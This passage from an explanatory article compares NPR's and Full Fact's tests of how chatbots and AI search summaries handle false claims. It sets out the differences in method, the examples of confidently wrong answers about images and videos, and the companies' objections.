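NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search results, counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The comparison favored search engines, because a page of results passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have clicked it.

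An answer could fail this test and still contain a useful warning. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published such a report. The claim came from a fake video imitating it. The warning that no official confirmation could be found appeared only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped earlier would have seen a false claim credited to a respected magazine, without the warning.

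NPR judged the gist of each answer and didn't check every sentence, so an answer that successfully debunked a claim could still have contained unsupported details. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

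Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the failed answers had provided useful context and links. The test was also small and used only English. Its results apply to propaganda that NewsGuard had already investigated, which is a small part of what people ask chatbots about.

### Claims that nobody had checked yet

Full Fact published a much less encouraging report in August 2026. Since February, its reporters had been asking three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about claims just before publishing their own fact-checks, and again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after.

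One claim concerned a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok said it showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv, saying that it showed a fire at a residential building in Corkidi Street and that the Israeli news outlet N12 had published it on 26 October 2024. A Gemini model also wrongly dated the video to October 2024.

ChatGPT's answer was specific but wrong about what the video showed. It included an outlet, a date and a street, the kind of detail an editor would want in a good explanation. A user who asked Gemini for a second opinion would have got the same month and year, and might reasonably have taken that as confirmation.

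The two tests don't contradict each other. Full Fact counted errors but didn't publish the number of questions, so nobody can calculate how often the models were right. Its 33 entries from before publication include 60 wrong answers, because several models often failed on the same claim. If the reporters had asked all five models about 60 claims, those errors would make up 20 percent of the answers, or 8 percent if they had asked about 150. Either rate would be compatible with NPR's result.

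The claims also differed. NPR's questions were about events, and a chatbot could answer them by finding reliable text. In Full Fact's list, 27 of the 33 entries from before publication concern a picture or video, and the model had to work out what it showed or whether it was real. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model couldn't open the link, it may have been guessing from the words around it.

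Timing probably mattered too. NewsGuard had already written a report on every false story in NPR's test, and some had been circulating for months. Full Fact asked its first round of questions before its own article existed, so a search was less likely to find a correction. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is often the case in the first hours after a rumour appears, when many people want to know if it is true.

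Full Fact also tested the models through their developer interfaces rather than the apps most people use. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then there were fact-checks for Gemini to find.

In the second round of questions, Full Fact's articles helped with some claims but not others. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all identified an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, and all three gave the correct answer after Full Fact published its article. But two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated picture of Earth as a genuine one from the Artemis II space mission. Grok's first answer to another question included an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Its answer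 after Full Fact's article appeared left out the quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.
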